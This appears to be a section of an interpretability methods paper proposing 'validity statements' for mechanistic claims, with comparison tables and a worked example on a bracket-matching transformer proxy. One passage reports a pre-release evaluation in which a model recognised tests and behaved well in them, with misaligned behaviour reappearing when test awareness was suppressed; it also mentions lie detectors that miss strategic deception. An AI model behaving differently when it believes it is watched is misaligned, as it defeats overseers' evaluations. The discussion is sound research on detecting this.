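Three other proposals address part of this. Joshi and colleagues end their paper with a checklist of seven entries: the quantity measured, the rung the method reaches, the rung the claim needs, whether the method's rung is at least as high as the claim's, the alternatives not ruled out, what the researcher varied to test robustness, and what the finding applies to "and not beyond". Sheng and Fu list what a circuit study should report, including the extraction rule, the pruning threshold, the tie-breaking rule and the random baseline. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V5 — Scope Honesty* requires a short statement of the model, the task, the conditions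 of the evidence and what remains untested.

| Entry in a validity statement | Lin and Liu | Joshi and colleagues | Sheng and Fu | Mechanistic Validity (scope statement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Network and checkpoint | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Inputs | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Observable and error measure | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| What was discarded, and the cutoff | No | No | Yes | Partly |
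| Assumptions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rivals not excluded | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Tests failed | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Conditions never tested | No | Partly | No | Yes |

The gaps arise because each proposal responds to a different mistake. Sheng and Fu found that an overlap between circuits almost vanished when they broke ties at random, so they want enough detail for someone else to repeat the extraction. Their list is the most exact of the four, but much of it applies only to circuits. The scope statement is meant to prevent claims that go beyond a result. The common overclaims it lists include calling something "the model's circuit" after finding it in one training run, and attributing a finding in GPT-2 Small to transformers in general. Mechanistic Validity covers several of the missing entries with separate criteria, such as one for ruling out alternatives.

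None of the four has a separate entry for failed tests. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to report what they varied, but not what failed as a result. This is a serious omission, because a failure is often the most useful result in a paper for someone deciding whether to rely on a description.

### A statement for the bracket network

Friedman and colleagues reported enough about their bracket-matching networks to fill in every entry for one proxy, which keeps four of the 32 dimensions.

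| Entry | Four-dimensional proxy |
|---|---|
| Claim and type | Restricting the second layer's queries and keys to four directions hardly changes the network's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. This describes the average effect of an intervention. It is not a claim that the network represents depth in four dimensions. |
| Networks and checkpoint | Two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer, from three training runs with different random starts. Final checkpoint, after 100,000 steps. |
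| Inputs used to build it | 1,000 training strings, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. |
| Inputs used to test it | 20,000 strings in each of four sets: familiar patterns (none longer than 30), short new patterns, long new patterns, and nesting up to 20 deep. |
| Observable and error | How often the network and proxy make the same prediction: nearly 100% on familiar patterns. A second measure compares their attention patterns. |
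| Discarded, and cutoff | The 28 directions that account for least of the variation in the queries and keys. The rest of the network is unchanged. |
| Assumptions | Directions that account for little variation in the 1,000 strings matter little to the predictions. Those strings resemble the ones on which people will use the proxy. |
| Rivals not excluded | Another set of four directions might work as well. The four may mostly preserve whether a depth is odd or even, and only roughly preserve the depth itself. |
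| Tests failed | New patterns, short and long, where the network is almost always right and the proxy often disagrees with it. Greater depth. A fresh random sample of strings like those used in training. |
| Never tested | Earlier checkpoints, larger networks on the same task, directions chosen using deeper strings, and both attention heads simplified together. |

In the last and most surprising of the failed tests, reported in an appendix, Friedman and colleagues drew new strings from the same distribution as the training set and removed any that the networks had already seen. Nearly all of the remaining strings had new patterns, since even 30 brackets can form more than nine million patterns. The results were almost the same as on the long new patterns. The proxy therefore fails on ordinary inputs as well as exotic ones, and the familiar patterns on which it succeeds are rare among new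 strings.

Filling in the table also exposes missing or unclear details. Friedman and colleagues show the proxy's agreement on new patterns in a graph but don't give the number in the text, and a good statement would include it. Their text defines the deep test set as strings nested at least 10 deep, but their table of examples implies more than 10, the training maximum. If strings exactly 10 deep are included, the set mixes depths seen in training with deeper ones.

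The number of networks also matters. With 20,000 strings, the sampling error in each network's agreement rate is small, but there are only three networks. If all three show the gap, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 37% of networks trained this way would show it.

A poor statement of the same result might read: "Four dimensions explain how transformers match brackets. The simplified model reproduces the original's predictions almost perfectly on held-out data."

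| Words | What they hide |
|---|---|
| "Four dimensions" | The researcher chose them from 1,000 training strings, and they apply to one attention head. |
| "explain how" | The evidence is agreement between outputs, which doesn't establish a mechanism. |
| "transformers" | Three small networks with two layers each. |
| "match brackets" | The networks themselves get about a quarter of the scored brackets wrong in deeper strings. |
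| "almost perfectly" | This holds for one test set out of four, and the statement omits the other three. |
| "held-out data" | The strings were new but their patterns were not. On an ordinary held-out sample, the proxy does much worse. |

The second sentence of the poor statement is literally true, because the test strings weren't in the training set. But most readers would take "held-out data" to mean a fresh random sample, and the proxy fails on such a sample. Adding the usual caution that "results may not generalize to other settings" wouldn't help, because that is true of every experiment and the failure here occurs in the original setting.

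### Objections to writing it all down

Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to raise barriers to publication, though some researchers will object that the paperwork slows down exploratory work. They argue that a paper with a narrow, clearly bounded claim contributes more than one whose wording overstates its evidence. Lin and Liu reject the related complaint that formal disclosure is premature, because researchers already rely on these assumptions whenever they interpret an intervention. Their rule also doesn't apply to researchers who make only descriptive claims.

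How much work a validity statement takes depends mostly on when someone has to write it. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to set a time limit on open-ended exploration, about two weeks in their own team, and then look for an objective test of what they have found. That is a sensible time to start a validity statement, because requiring one for every hunch would be wasteful. Once a result is ready for others to use, most of the information for the statement already exists. The bracket table, for example, needed no new experiments.

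Lin and Liu also worry that assumption sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to tell real disclosures from perfunctory ones. Boilerplate seems a bigger danger than the extra work. One way to check an entry is to see whether it could be pasted unchanged into an unrelated paper. An entry such as "The proxy disagrees with the network on new bracket patterns" could not be, and it helps users avoid a particular kind of input.

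Pragmatic interpretability raises a deeper objection. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to judge methods by what they achieve on well-chosen tasks, not by how closely they approximate a network. Their main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with recognizing tests. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood the model very incompletely, but they showed that the 0% couldn't be trusted. On this view, listing everything the description leaves out would have added little.

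The example shows that a very incomplete description can be enough for an important decision. But the decision depended on the modest claim that the model behaved worse when its awareness of being tested was suppressed. Treating 8% as the model's true rate of misbehavior also requires assuming that subtracting the direction didn't itself cause misbehavior. Nanda and colleagues identify side effects of the intervention as a core difficulty in this kind of work. A validity statement would list side effects as a rival explanation until someone ruled them out, and the developer could still act on the modest claim.

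A method can also be useful in some settings and not others, as the pragmatists' own examples show. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. They also expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of their proposal, warns that the harder researchers optimize for a practical test, the more likely the test is to diverge from the goal it stands for. Joshi and colleagues add that edits to a model's knowledge can revert when someone paraphrases the question. A claim that a method works therefore needs to specify where it works, just as a claim that a description is accurate needs to specify where it applies.

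The pragmatists are right, in particular, that a validity statement should say how small the error must be for a given use. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders as measured by reconstruction error and sparsity, and in hindsight they couldn't tell what a given error meant or how small it needed to be. A reader who is given an error but no use has the same problem. An auditor can decide whether to use a proxy if the statement is "The proxy predicts refusals correctly on 97% of requests of this kind, and this audit needs 95%", whereas "The loss rises by 0.05" is hard to act on. If a researcher claims only that a description is useful, the entries for assumptions and rivals can be short, because the researcher isn't claiming to have found the mechanism.

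### What to do about an untested condition

Authors can warn users about failures they haven't found by listing the assumptions that would lead to failures if false, and by reporting exactly what they tested so that users can treat everything else as untested. They don't need to list every untested condition, but they should name the ones a user is most likely to meet.

A researcher can abuse this freedom by redrawing the boundary after seeing the results. A proxy that fails on new patterns can be relabeled "valid for familiar patterns", which is honest only if the statement also reports the failure. To keep researchers from adjusting the scope to fit the outcome, Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes registering a prediction before generating the test data, then testing it blind on networks not used to develop the claim. *Mechanistic Validity*,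 in *Verdict Tier 5*, reserves its highest grade for claims whose boundary someone has tested. An empty entry for failed tests is therefore suspicious, because it may mean that nobody tested the description in conditions where it would fail.

A user should treat an untested condition as unknown, not as a pass or a failure. If every untested input counted as a failure, nobody could use a description to predict anything new. The user can look for a reason why the result should extend to the new condition. For the straight-line approximation to tanh, the reason is a calculation that bounds the error at every input in a stated range, tested or not. The bracket proxy has no such support. Friedman and colleagues said they couldn't predict where the network would place deeper strings among its activations, because they hadn't worked out what its earlier layers do. Resemblance to familiar inputs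 isn't enough of a reason either, since the proxy failed on short new patterns that looked much like the familiar ones.

Without such a reason, the user can run the proxy and the network side by side under the new condition, which takes minutes for a small network. If the two agree on 299 independently chosen inputs, the user can add to the statement that, with 95% confidence, they disagree on no more than 1% of inputs under that condition.

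Sometimes neither option is available, for instance because an outside auditor has the proxy but not the original network. The auditor can then treat the proxy's output only as a guess, and whether a guess is good enough depends on the consequences of being wrong. The auditor can use it to choose which attention head to examine next, since a mistake wastes an afternoon, but not to certify that a chatbot will refuse a dangerous request in an untested language.
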